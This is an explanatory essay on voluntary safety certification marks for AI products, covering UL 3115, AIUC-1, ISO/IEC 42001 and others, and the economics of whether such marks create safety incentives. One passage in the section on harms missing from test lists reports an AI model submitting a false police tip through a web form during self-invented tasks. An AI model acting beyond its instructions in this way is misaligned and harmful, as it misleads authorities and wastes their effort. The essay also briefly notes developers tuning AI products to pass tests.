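# Can voluntary safety certification marks work for AI products?

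## What voluntary safety marks are and which exist for AI

A voluntary safety mark is a seal showing that a product, or the company behind it, met a safety standard. No law requires the seller to get one. Electrical goods have carried such marks for more than a century. Since 2023, standards bodies, testing companies and start-ups have introduced similar marks for AI, and by late 2026 a company selling an AI product can choose from at least half a dozen.

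All of these marks address the same problem, which is that buyers cannot see how safe an AI product is. A trial run shows how the product handles the requests someone thought to try, but very little about the rare request that leads an AI agent (a program that takes actions, such as making payments or changing files, as well as writing text) to hand over customer records. Using the product does not prove it is safe either, because an agent that has leaked nothing in six months may just have been lucky. Buyers also never notice some failures, such as a hiring tool rejecting good applicants.

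### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars. An owner knows from experience whether a car is a bad one, a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, which is less than a good car is worth to its owner, so the owners of good cars keep them. Average quality and the price then fall, and the owners of the next-best cars leave too. In Akerlof's numerical version, quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars that are worth *p* or less to them. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no cars sell.

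An AI developer that spends heavily on safety is in roughly the same position as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's model. If buyers cannot tell its product from one made with less care, they will not pay extra for it. The analogy is imperfect because Akerlof's owners know what they are selling, whereas an AI developer may only partly know how its product will behave. An outside test could therefore inform the seller as well as the buyer.

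Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, among them guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates, and added that the certifying body has to be credible. An extension of the car example, which is not Akerlof's own, shows why. If a trustworthy inspector puts a seal on every car of quality 1 or more, sealed cars average 1.5, which is worth 2.25 to a buyer. The owner of the very best car wants 2, so any price between 2 and 2.25 sells all the sealed cars. The unsealed cars still find no buyers. But an inspector can make mistakes, including a *false pass*, which is a mark given to a product below the level that the mark stands for. If more than a fifth of the substandard cars get the seal, the average sealed car is worth less than 2 to a buyer and the owners of the best cars withdraw. Above a quarter, no sealed car sells at any price. Those fractions apply only to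 this toy example, but they illustrate how few false passes it can take to ruin a mark. The seal in this example also only sorts the cars and does not improve them.

### From standard to buyer

A safety mark begins with a standard, a written set of requirements. The *scheme owner* writes the standard and owns the mark. The *certifier* assesses the product or company and grants or refuses the mark. An accreditation body may check that the certifier is competent and independent, which is called *accreditation*. The seller applies for the mark and displays it if the application succeeds. The buyer sees a logo or a line on a website and has to rely on all the other parties.

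Under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI, different organizations fill these roles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard. As the policy institute CEPA notes, ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certifiers do that, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ANAB, the American accreditation body, first accredited a certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025. That first certifier was the audit firm Schellman. Britain's national accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026.

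IAS (2021), another accreditation body, describes reviewing the certifier's own management system, assessing its work on site and watching its auditors audit a client. It adds that accreditation does not imply endorsement of the products the certifier approves. Accreditation is therefore evidence about the certifier, and only indirectly about the products. ISO does not require certifiers to be accredited, so a buyer looking at an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has reason to check whether an accredited body issued it.

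Other schemes involve fewer organizations. UL Solutions, the American testing company behind the UL mark on electrical goods, wrote its own AI safety criteria and assesses products against them. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes how the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) holds nearly every role in AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. AIUC, which also sells insurance for AI agents, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and accredits the audit firms. An "accredited AIUC-1 auditor" has therefore been approved by AIUC, not by an outside body.

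### Labels that resemble a voluntary mark

EU law requires toys, machinery and medical devices to carry the CE mark, which looks like a safety seal, before they go on the market. For many kinds of product, the manufacturer does the assessment and signs the declaration itself, so the mark is less of an outside verdict than many shoppers suppose. The EU's AI Act extends CE marking to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, though CEPA reports that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding obligations for those systems to 2027 and 2028. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard written to help companies comply with the Act. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no such presumption. Connecticut and California have taken a middle course, with 2026 laws that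 give official standing to approved private assessors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

A self-declared label is backed only by the seller's word. Readers need some care to distinguish it from a certified mark, because both can appear on the same page. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry called STAR in which technology suppliers describe their security. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that a listing can show the standards a provider says it follows and, since July 2026, an AIUC-1 trustmark, which requires an outside assessment.

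Labels that identify content as AI-made are another category, separate from safety marks. The trade site Disrupts attaches one to its own articles. Its *UK government fund backs AI agent verification pilot with Conscium* (2026) carries the notice "AI level 2 of 5", with an explanation that an AI assistant drafted the text and a named editor checked it. The label describes how the article was produced and has no bearing on whether the AI assistant is safe to use.

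For AI, the most important distinction is between product certificates and management-system certificates. A *product certificate* concerns how a particular product was built or behaved under test. A *management-system certificate* concerns a company's procedures, including whether it assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and responds when something goes wrong. A company can follow every procedure and still ship a dangerous product. The ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificate held by Auditdata (2026), a Copenhagen company, includes the statement that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* makes the same distinction, placing ISO/IEC 42001 at the organisation level and UL's own criteria at the product level.

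### The AI marks on offer in late 2026

**UL 3115** is UL Solutions' set of criteria for products that contain AI. UL Solutions (2025) published it on 31 October 2025 as an "outline of investigation", the company's term for criteria it develops itself when a technology has no established UL standard. A product that meets them may carry the UL mark. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells' energy management system for data centres, after an assessment of an AI agent that forecasts power supply and demand and advises human operators. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, software that monitors and controls buildings. UL Solutions also sells a separate check on the accuracy of AI marketing claims, which is not a safety certificate.

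**AIUC-1** is a certification standard for AI agents. AIUC came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Certification combines an annual review of a company's operational, legal and technical controls with quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC does the technical testing, and outside firms audit the rest. Schellman was the first of these firms, BSI offers an audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026) announced its full approval on 4 November. Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and buyers need to check whether the certified agent is the one on sale. Companies that pass get a certificate, an audit report and a badge for their website or sales material (Fin,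 *AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to audit firms, announced its certificate in May.

**ISO/IEC 42001** dates from December 2023 and is the management-system certificate described above. A companion standard, ISO/IEC (2025) 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify against it. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, though CEPA notes that those of large companies such as AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. CEPA calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". Companies do use it that way, but the description fits poorly with the sentence on Auditdata's certificate. OpenAI's certificate means that an auditor examined its procedures for managing risk, and it doesn't cover the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

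Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, awards **the AI Trust Mark** to AI products, mostly on evidence about process. According to Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, assessors review documentation, risk management, data handling and human oversight in the product's development, but the mark does not currently include direct testing of the AI model for bias, accuracy or explainability. The assessment takes four to twelve weeks, depending on the product's risk level. The mark lasts two years, with an audit each year.

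**The AIQA Certified Product Seal** is the newest of the five. AIQA Global, a Chicago firm, launched it on 5 November 2026. Its subject is in the title of the launch press release, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (AIQA Global, 2026). The firm began by rating companies. In April it introduced a score for how well an organisation governs its use of AI, aimed at investors, insurers and company boards (AIQA Global, 2026). That score draws on 250 factors, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

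| Mark | What assessors examine | Who assesses | Known holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | A particular AI-based product, for its intended use | UL Solutions | Two announced by March 2026: Qcells, Omniconn |
| AIUC-1 | A chosen AI agent, plus the company's controls | AIUC, with approved audit firms | Total unclear; Fieldguide is one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | Private certifiers, many of them accredited | Total unclear; AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among them |
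| AI Trust Mark | The development process behind a product | Nemko | Unclear |
| AIQA seal | How a company runs the AI in a product | AIQA Global | Unclear; launched November 2026 |

More schemes are arriving, and several build on existing ones. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' body, joined with AIUC to offer a new certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of the business risk in AI systems and agents. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the report that accountants already write on a service company's data controls. The engineering association IEEE certifies the ethics governance of AI systems, and the City of Vienna holds one of its certificates. IEEE's description of the programme also includes an intermediate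 tier, in which individual assessors examine products that have not gone through full certification. *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* (ABC UK) announces an ethical AI certificate for media and advertising companies. TrustArc sells a responsible-AI certification alongside its older TRUSTe privacy seal. It advertises more than 10,000 certificates, but these are for the TRUSTe seal and don't show how many AI companies have signed up. A British government investment fund is piloting a platform from the company Conscium for certifying agents as safe for sensitive government work, according to Disrupts.

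It is harder to establish how many companies want these marks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* listed limited market demand among the gaps in AI certification, along with doubts about whether the standards were ready. More marks have become available since then, but the evidence of demand is mixed. The Cloud Security Alliance lists pressure from customers and purchasing departments among the reasons to seek AIUC-1, and the largest AI developers have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, though that attests to procedures. The product-level certificates with named holders cover an energy manager, a building platform and a set of agents for auditors, none of which a household would buy.

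Counting certificates would not settle whether they do any good. Suppose that in a few years certified AI agents leak data half as often as uncertified ones. Certification might have caused the difference because companies fixed faults in order to pass, which would be a *safety effect*. Or careful companies might have been the ones that applied, and their agents would have leaked less without any certificate, which would be a *selection effect*. Buyers could still gain in the second case, since the mark would help them find the safer product. Economists call this *signalling*, where a seller takes a costly step that informs buyers about quality, whether or not the step changes that quality. It is also possible that marked products are no safer than the rest and the mark is only an advertisement.

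## How a mark can lead sellers to make safer products

A safety mark can reduce harm by helping buyers find products that are already safer, but it can make products safer only by giving sellers a reason to spend money on safety.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes two examples from food that illustrate the difference. After American cereal makers were allowed to advertise the health benefits of fibre, shoppers switched to higher-fibre cereals, which is sorting. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Most of that fall came from better hygiene in restaurants and home kitchens, and little came from diners choosing cleaner restaurants. But the restaurant grades were compulsory, whereas the seller of an unsafe AI product can choose not to apply for a voluntary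 mark.

Sorting helps buyers, but once the safest products carry a mark, the unmarked ones are riskier on average than the whole market used to be, so buyers pay less for them. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that the market for unmarked products can collapse as a result, and that buyers and sellers together can be worse off than without certification, even before counting the cost of the certificates.

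### When buyers treat silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers need very little pressure to reveal how good their products are. Economists call this well-known argument *unravelling*.

Suppose AI products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and buyers will pay one unit of money for each point they expect. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody proves anything, every product sells for the average, 5. A seller with a score of 10 can double its price by proving it, and every other seller above 5 also gains by disclosing. The remaining products now average 2.5, so sellers above 2.5 disclose too. This continues until only the seller with the lowest score has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers correctly assume that a product without proof has the lowest score. Each extra point of safety then raises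 a product's price by one unit, so disclosure alone gives sellers an incentive to improve.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, several of them strong. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If proving a score costs 2, a seller with a score of 4 gets 4 − 2 = 2 by disclosing. It gets the same by staying silent, because the silent products then range from 0 to 4 and average 2. Sellers with scores below 4, who make up 40% of the market, therefore stay silent and have no reason to make small improvements that buyers will never see.

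Disclosing an AI system's weaknesses can harm a company well beyond the cost of testing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that documents these weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that publishes little avoids that risk. The paper makes a case for certification and does not measure how much such disclosures have harmed anyone, but the risk it describes is a plausible reason for companies to stay silent. A certificate might reduce the risk, since a company can show that it passed without publishing the faults its testers found.

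Unravelling also needs buyers who notice when a seller says nothing and draw the right conclusion. If buyers in the example assumed that a product was average when its seller said nothing, every seller below 5 would do better by staying silent, even if disclosure were free. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of AI products seldom get such feedback, because serious failures are rare and some stay hidden.

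Unravelling failed in the American market for salad dressing. Before a law required fat content on labels, many producers of fattier dressings left it off, although stating it was cheap and credible. The dressings without a stated fat content still varied widely in fat, which would not be expected if shoppers had assumed the worst about them. After the law forced producers to disclose, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

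A seller may also stay silent because it doesn't know its own quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) describes a result that Ronald Dye published in 1985: if some sellers have no information about their own quality, sellers with bad information can hide among them. Buyers of AI agents face this problem, because a buyer who sees no safety results cannot tell whether the developer tested its agent and disliked the outcome or never ran the test. A mark that buyers expected every serious company to seek would make it harder to believe that a silent developer had never run the test.

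### Costly signals

Michael Spence's theory of signalling, from the early 1970s, explains how buyers can learn about quality when sellers cannot prove it directly. His example was education. Employers cannot see a worker's ability, but studying takes less effort for able workers. If graduates earn enough more than others, able workers will get degrees and less able ones will not find it worth the effort. Employers can then use degrees to identify able workers, even if the courses taught them nothing.

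Sellers may all pay the same fee for a safety mark. In that case, the mark can signal safety only if careless sellers are more likely to fail the test and therefore expect less in return for the fee. If unsafe products pass as often as safe ones, even a very high fee won't distinguish careful sellers from careless ones.

Signalling of this kind makes no product safer, and it may waste resources. Asseyer and Weksler point out that in their model every product sells with or without a certificate, so the cost of certifying is a pure loss to society. They add that this changes if sellers can invest in quality before certification, because information can then influence what they build.

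### The seller's decision

Whether a mark leads a seller to invest depends on six quantities:

- *V* is the extra revenue the seller would earn from the mark if every buyer responded to it.
- *a* is the share of buyers who do respond.
- *s* is the chance that a safe product passes the test.
- *f* is the chance that an unsafe product passes, which is a false pass.
- *k* is the cost of making the product safe, after subtracting any savings the seller would make anyway, such as fewer accidents to clean up.
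- *F* is the fee, including staff time spent on the application.

A seller whose product is currently unsafe has three options. It can make the product safe and apply, which brings in *asV* − *k* − *F* on average. It can apply with the product as it is, which brings in *afV* − *F*. Or it can stay out and get nothing. An applicant therefore prefers to invest if

*a*(*s* − *f*)*V* > *k*

and applying with a safe product pays if

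*asV* > *k* + *F*.

The mark leads the seller to make its product safer only when both conditions hold. The table shows some cases with *V* = 9, *k* = 3, *F* = 2 and *s* = 1, in any unit of money.

| Buyers who respond (*a*) | Chance of a false pass (*f*) | Gain from investing and applying | Gain from applying without investing | Seller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | −2 | Invests and applies |
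| 40% | 0 | −1.4 | −2 | Does not apply |
| 100% | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Invests and applies |
| 100% | 0.8 | 4 | 5.2 | Applies without investing |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Applies without investing |

If every buyer responds to the mark and the test is perfect, the seller invests in safety and gains 4. If only 40% of buyers respond, the seller does not apply for the mark, however good the test is. To break even, the seller needs 56% of buyers to respond, which is the cost of safety plus the cost of applying, divided by what the mark earns when every buyer responds: (3 + 2)/9. If every buyer responds but an unsafe product has more than a 0.67 chance of passing, the seller applies and spends nothing on safety.

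The third and fifth rows use the same test, which half of unsafe products pass. That is strict enough to make the seller invest when every buyer responds, but not when 60% do, because the smaller reward no longer covers the cost of the work. A mark that few buyers notice therefore needs a stricter test than a well-known mark, but will probably have less money to pay for it. Wrongly failing safe products also weakens the seller's incentive to invest. If *s* is 0.8 instead of 1, the highest tolerable chance of a false pass drops from 0.67 to 0.47, even when every buyer responds.

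Halving the fee to 1 would lower the break-even share of buyers from 56% to 44% and bring in more applicants. But it would not give an applicant more reason to invest, because the fee is not part of the first condition, and it would make gambling on a false pass cheaper. Subsidised certification, which governments sometimes offer to small companies, has the same limitation.

A seller whose product is already safe has a *k* of zero, so it applies once *asV* exceeds *F*, which in this example happens when 22% of buyers respond. If the test is perfect and between 22% and 56% of buyers respond, only companies that were already safe will apply. Marked products would then be safer on average than unmarked ones, but only because of which companies applied.

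These calculations hold *V* fixed, which makes a bad mark look better than it is. Buyers pay a premium because they think marked products are safer, so *V* would fall as they learned of false passes. A seller that passes without investing benefits from a reputation that more careful sellers helped to build. In the example, once *V* drops below 5, the careful sellers can't recover what they spend on safety and the fee, and they leave too. How fast this happens depends on how quickly people discover failures. For AI that could be slow, whether unsafe products passed because the test missed their faults or because developers had tuned them to the test.

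### What a certifier gains by revealing little

A certifier also chooses how accurate its test is, and one that sells marks for profit may not want to tell buyers very much. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a market with a single certifier and sellers who know the quality of their own products. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and the sellers decide whether to pay. In a class of such markets, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the total gain that buyers and sellers make from trading.

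The scores from 0 to 10 help explain this surprising result, though the numbers are not Lizzeri's. Suppose the certifier gives its mark to every seller that pays, and buyers assume that any product without it is the worst on the market. A marked product sells for the average, 5, and an unmarked one for nothing. Every seller will then pay a fee of just under 5, so the certifier collects almost all the value of the market while telling buyers nothing. Publishing exact scores would earn it much less, because sellers with low scores would stay away. Its best flat fee would be 2.5, and only sellers with scores above 5 would apply. Its income would average 1.25 per product on the market, a quarter of what it earns by giving the mark to everyone who pays. The minimal standard matters when some products are so bad that buyers are better off without them. The certifier then has to screen those out,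 but it gains nothing from a stricter standard.

Lizzeri's certifier takes no bribes and makes no false statements. Sellers pay it because buyers would suspect them if they didn't. But *s* and *f* are the same above the minimal standard, so the first condition cannot hold there, and no seller has a reason to improve a product beyond that standard.

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation. In the example, a second certifier could offer to publish exact scores for a fee of 2. The seller with a score of 10 would switch, because it would keep 8 instead of almost nothing. As the best sellers leave, the average product with the empty mark gets worse, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to follow, much as in unravelling. Dranove and Jin, reviewing the later theory, caution that some information stays hidden unless competition is perfect, and that having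 several certifiers also lets sellers shop around for an easy one.

Quality is fixed in Lizzeri's model. If sellers instead choose how much to spend on quality, a mark that reveals nothing about it also hurts the certifier, because sellers would spend nothing and buyers would have little to pay for. *A monopolistic market for certification*, a 1997 working paper by Albano and Lizzeri that led to a 2001 journal article, analyses this case. The monopoly certifier in their model reveals enough to make sellers invest in quality, but sellers invest less than they would if buyers could see quality for themselves. Quality ends up at the level a single powerful buyer would choose.

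The certifier can reveal quality exactly and charge more for a better result, or it can charge a flat fee and grade imprecisely. Its profit is the same either way, and sellers underinvest in both cases. So a precise test does not guarantee a strong incentive, because the fee may absorb much of what a seller would gain by improving. *V* and *F* are also not really independent, because a certifier with no rivals can raise *F* when its mark becomes more valuable.

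The certifier in this model also has to commit to its criteria before sellers decide how much to invest. A company can't build towards a standard it hasn't seen, and it will hesitate to spend money if the certifier might relax the standard later. UL Solutions published its criteria for AI products more than four months before it announced the first certificates, which at least gave other developers a standard to build towards.

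### What a pass mark rewards

Most safety marks are pass-fail, so buyers learn that a product met the standard but not by how much. The incentive to improve therefore falls mainly on sellers just below the standard. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies the problem in general terms, with certification as one application. In its model, an applicant can improve before the assessment, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement.

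Suppose a mark is worth 4.5 to a seller after the fee, and raising a product's safety score by *d* points costs *d*²/2. Three points cost 4.5, so no seller will raise a score by more than three points. If the pass mark is 6, sellers with products between 3 and 6 improve them to exactly 6. Products above 6 don't change because extra safety earns their sellers nothing, and neither do products below 3, because reaching 6 would cost more than the mark is worth. If the pass mark rises to 8, sellers with products between 5 and 8 improve them to 8, but products between 3 and 5, which would have improved under the easier standard, no longer do. A scheme owner that tightens its standard is therefore choosing between these groups, and the products that no longer improve may be the most dangerous ones.

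Augias and Perez-Richet nonetheless find that a pass-fail rule is best for a body that wants to select the highest quality. Under the alternatives they consider, a better product has a higher chance of passing but no certainty. This encourages improvement at the top, but some applicants who invested fail, and others at the bottom are discouraged. The result assumes the cost function above and that very good applicants are progressively rarer. It does not cover labels with several grades, such as bronze, silver and gold. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) finds that, under standard assumptions, simple rules such as pass-fail are also optimal when certification is meant to make producers supply better products.

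Coarse marks also attract more applicants. A seller with a mediocre product gains little from a label that marks it as mediocre, but may well pay for one that groups it with better products. For this reason, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that a less exact grade can leave the public better informed overall. They note that Underwriters Laboratories, the American body behind the UL mark, typically keeps exact test results confidential. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a very precise certificate lets a profit-seeking certifier charge so much that only some sellers buy it, while a coarser one can attract every seller. They compare Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label, which covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, with credit ratings, which use a scale of some 20 steps and cover only about half of US municipal bonds.

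The pass marks in use may still be too low. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to have tested, and that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard. AI vendors have some of that choice over what is tested under AIUC-1, because they can pick which agent to submit.

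The same trade-offs apply when a certifier chooses between examining a company's effort and examining the resulting product. Camboni and Carnehl call these input tests and output tests. Rewarding effort directly can be a strong incentive, but an input test guarantees nothing about the output, and a market that relies on one can end up with no company investing. Under the best pass-fail design in their model, an applicant passes by either meeting a high output standard or meeting a lower one and also showing enough effort. Management-system certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 are close to pure input tests. AIUC-1 examines both a company's controls and an agent's behaviour, but that alone doesn't make it the best design in Camboni and Carnehl's model.

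Sellers will also favour whatever the certifier measures. Dranove and Jin describe a study of American nursing homes, which had to report publicly on some aspects of their care but not others. Quality did not improve significantly on the reported aspects, and it got worse on the unreported ones. If an AI mark tested for data leaks but not for bad medical advice, a developer with a fixed safety budget would have a reason to move money from preventing bad advice to preventing leaks.

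### Competition between companies that use AI

The models so far cover sellers in general, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) deals with AI specifically. It includes no voluntary mark, so it helps show how much safety the market might supply without one.

Tsoy assumes one provider of a language model and several companies that build products on it, such as rival travel agencies that use the model in a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each company over an access fee. Each company then decides how much further safety training to pay for, and finally the companies compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a traveller bad legal advice, cost the companies money through fines or lost reputation. More safety training makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns. The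 provider bears none of these costs directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

The main result is that competition generally leads companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Much of that gain is a loss to the rivals, so companies acting together to maximise their total profit would invest less in safety.

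In Tsoy's model, more competition does not necessarily mean more safety. One example using its formulas assumes that products are moderately close substitutes, accident costs halve when safety data doubles, and the provider does little safety work itself. With two companies, the safety level is about 15% above the one that maximises industry profit. With five, the gap is about 53%, but the safety level itself is 17% lower than with two, because each company sells less and has less to gain from avoiding accidents. In both cases, safety remains a little below the level that would be best for the companies and their customers together.

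The model provider may invest too little in safety because, through bargaining, it gets only part of the benefit its safety work brings to every company that uses the model. When the provider does more, those companies cut their own safety spending, although the total never falls. A mark that rewards only the finished product would do little to fix any underinvestment by the provider, which would gain only indirectly, through whatever higher access fees it could negotiate.

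In Tsoy's model, companies invest in safety because accidents cost them money, and they know how much safer their spending will make their products. Customers in the model never choose a product because it is safer. If a mark moved sales towards safer products, it would probably act like an increase in the cost of accidents, which raises investment in the model. But this assumes that the mark tracks safety accurately and that buyers respond to it, the same conditions on *s*, *f* and *a* as before.

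Tsoy acknowledges that the model covers frequent, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that companies are identical and that access to AI gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive out the rest, which Tsoy concedes may not hold in fast-changing industries. The results follow mathematically from assumed cost curves, without data on what companies spend.

### Harm to people who are not buyers

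In all of these models, the reward for safety is money that buyers pay or sellers save. That money reflects little of the harm an AI product does to anyone else. For instance, job applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects have no say in its purchase. A company that buys an AI agent may care a great deal whether it leaks the company's files, but much less whether a criminal could use the same agent to break into someone else's.

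Suppose a safety measure costs the seller 3, saves buyers 1 and saves other people 20. Society would gain 18, but *V* is at most 1 because the measure is worth only 1 to the people paying. No seller will spend 3 to earn 1, even if the test is perfect and buyers are fully attentive. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI certificates to cover outcomes for everyone a system affects, and they expect the market to reward companies that earn them. It is hard to see why buyers would provide that reward for benefits that go to outsiders.

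In an extension of the model, Tsoy adds harm for which companies do not compensate their customers, and finds that counting this harm can lower the best level of safety investment. Safety training lowers the companies' costs, so they sell more, and more use brings more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If training can prevent most of the harm, more investment is better, as one would expect.

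A scheme owner can partly solve the problem by putting protections for outsiders in the same standard as protections for buyers. In the first row of the table, the seller gains 4 from a mark that buyers want for their own protection. The standard could require protections for outsiders that cost nearly 4 more, and the seller would still invest and apply. If only 70% of buyers responded, those extra protections would have to cost less than 1.3. A rival certifier could also offer a mark without them, which would be cheaper for the seller and just as good for its buyers.

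## What an AI safety test can certify, and for how long

A safety mark rewards safety only if unsafe products seldom pass, and how often they pass depends on what the test can detect. AI agents lack all the features that make an electric kettle easy to test. A kettle has few dangers, mainly shocks, burns and fires, and a laboratory can provoke each of them by boiling the kettle dry or soaking its base. It works the same way in every kitchen, and being tested doesn't change how it behaves. The factory makes thousands of nearly identical copies, and the kettle on sale in November has the same design as the one that passed in March.

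### Harms missing from the list

An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. According to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Sigman, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, an agent typically goes through hundreds of decision cycles before a person sees the result, if anyone does. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model found a police tip form and submitted a false tip, which a spam filter caught. People who write safety tests, like the people who wrote those instructions, have difficulty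 anticipating everything a model might do.

A test can miss even a harm on the list if that harm is rare. Suppose a tester sends an agent 1,000 typical requests and it leaks no data. Its true leak rate could still be 0.3%, because an agent with that rate gets through 1,000 requests without a leak about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000). At 10,000 requests a day, that rate would mean about 30 leaks daily. The calculation also assumes the tester's requests resemble those the agent will receive in use, which is hard to know beforehand.

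AIUC-1 deals with this partly by repeating its tests. AIUC attached the standard's July 2026 release to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 requirements in force, some of them optional. Most concern a company's own controls, such as limits on the data an agent can reach, activity logs and plans for handling failures. Six call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers red-team the agent and check for harmful output (such as high-risk advice, bias and deception), answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools (such as issuing a refund without authority), and any other risks the company has listed itself.

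The company should know its product best, so it makes sense to let it add to the list, but this also gives it some say over what the testers look for. AIUC-1 is less thorough on harm to outsiders. The company must "implement or document guardrails" against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but those two requirements do not themselves call for outside tests.

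UL 3115 nominally covers similar ground. When UL Solutions launched the service, it promised "testing and assessments" of qualities such as robustness, privacy, fairness and security. UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), a May interview with its chief scientist, Robert Slone, describes a narrower service. Slone said that UL was delivering it "entirely through document review", with customers submitting documents that show how they built their systems. He also said that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions, which is hard to reconcile with his first statement unless UL mostly reads the results of the developer's own tests. UL's contract terms do allow code review and product demonstrations. But a shopper who knows the UL mark from kettles could easily assume that someone in a laboratory tried to make the AI fail, and by Slone's account that was not happening in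 May.

### One model in many settings

A certifier can mostly ignore where a kettle will be used, but the same AI model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Brinsa compares an assistant that drafts emails for a person to check with an agent that can send them, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both may use the same model, but a single approval for the two would hide the decision that created most of the risk, which was to give the agent these extra abilities.

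AIUC made the same argument to the Financial Stability Board, writing that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot show whether a bank has put proper controls on the agent it built with that model. The assessor needs to look at the whole arrangement, including the agent's instructions, the data and tools it can reach, its spending limits and the points at which a person must approve its actions. AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest, since it sells such assessments, but the argument is right. An agent that can refund $20,000 presents a different risk from an otherwise identical agent that can refund only $20.

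UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for AI safety certificates, dated 20 February, do not extend one product's certificate to another product that incorporates it. If a software company gets an AI component certified and a manufacturer builds it into a hospital bed, the component's certificate does not cover the bed. UL alone decides which requirements apply, and it may write criteria for products that have none.

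Tying certificates to particular settings makes them more accurate but more expensive, because a company with 20 differently configured agents may need 20 assessments. An AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman, who says that companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest. That order would be the most useful for buyers, but Sigman doesn't mention any requirement to follow it.

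### Updates after the test

AI products change often. A developer may switch to a new model, rewrite the model's instructions or connect it to another database. The company that supplies the model may also update it without any action by the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

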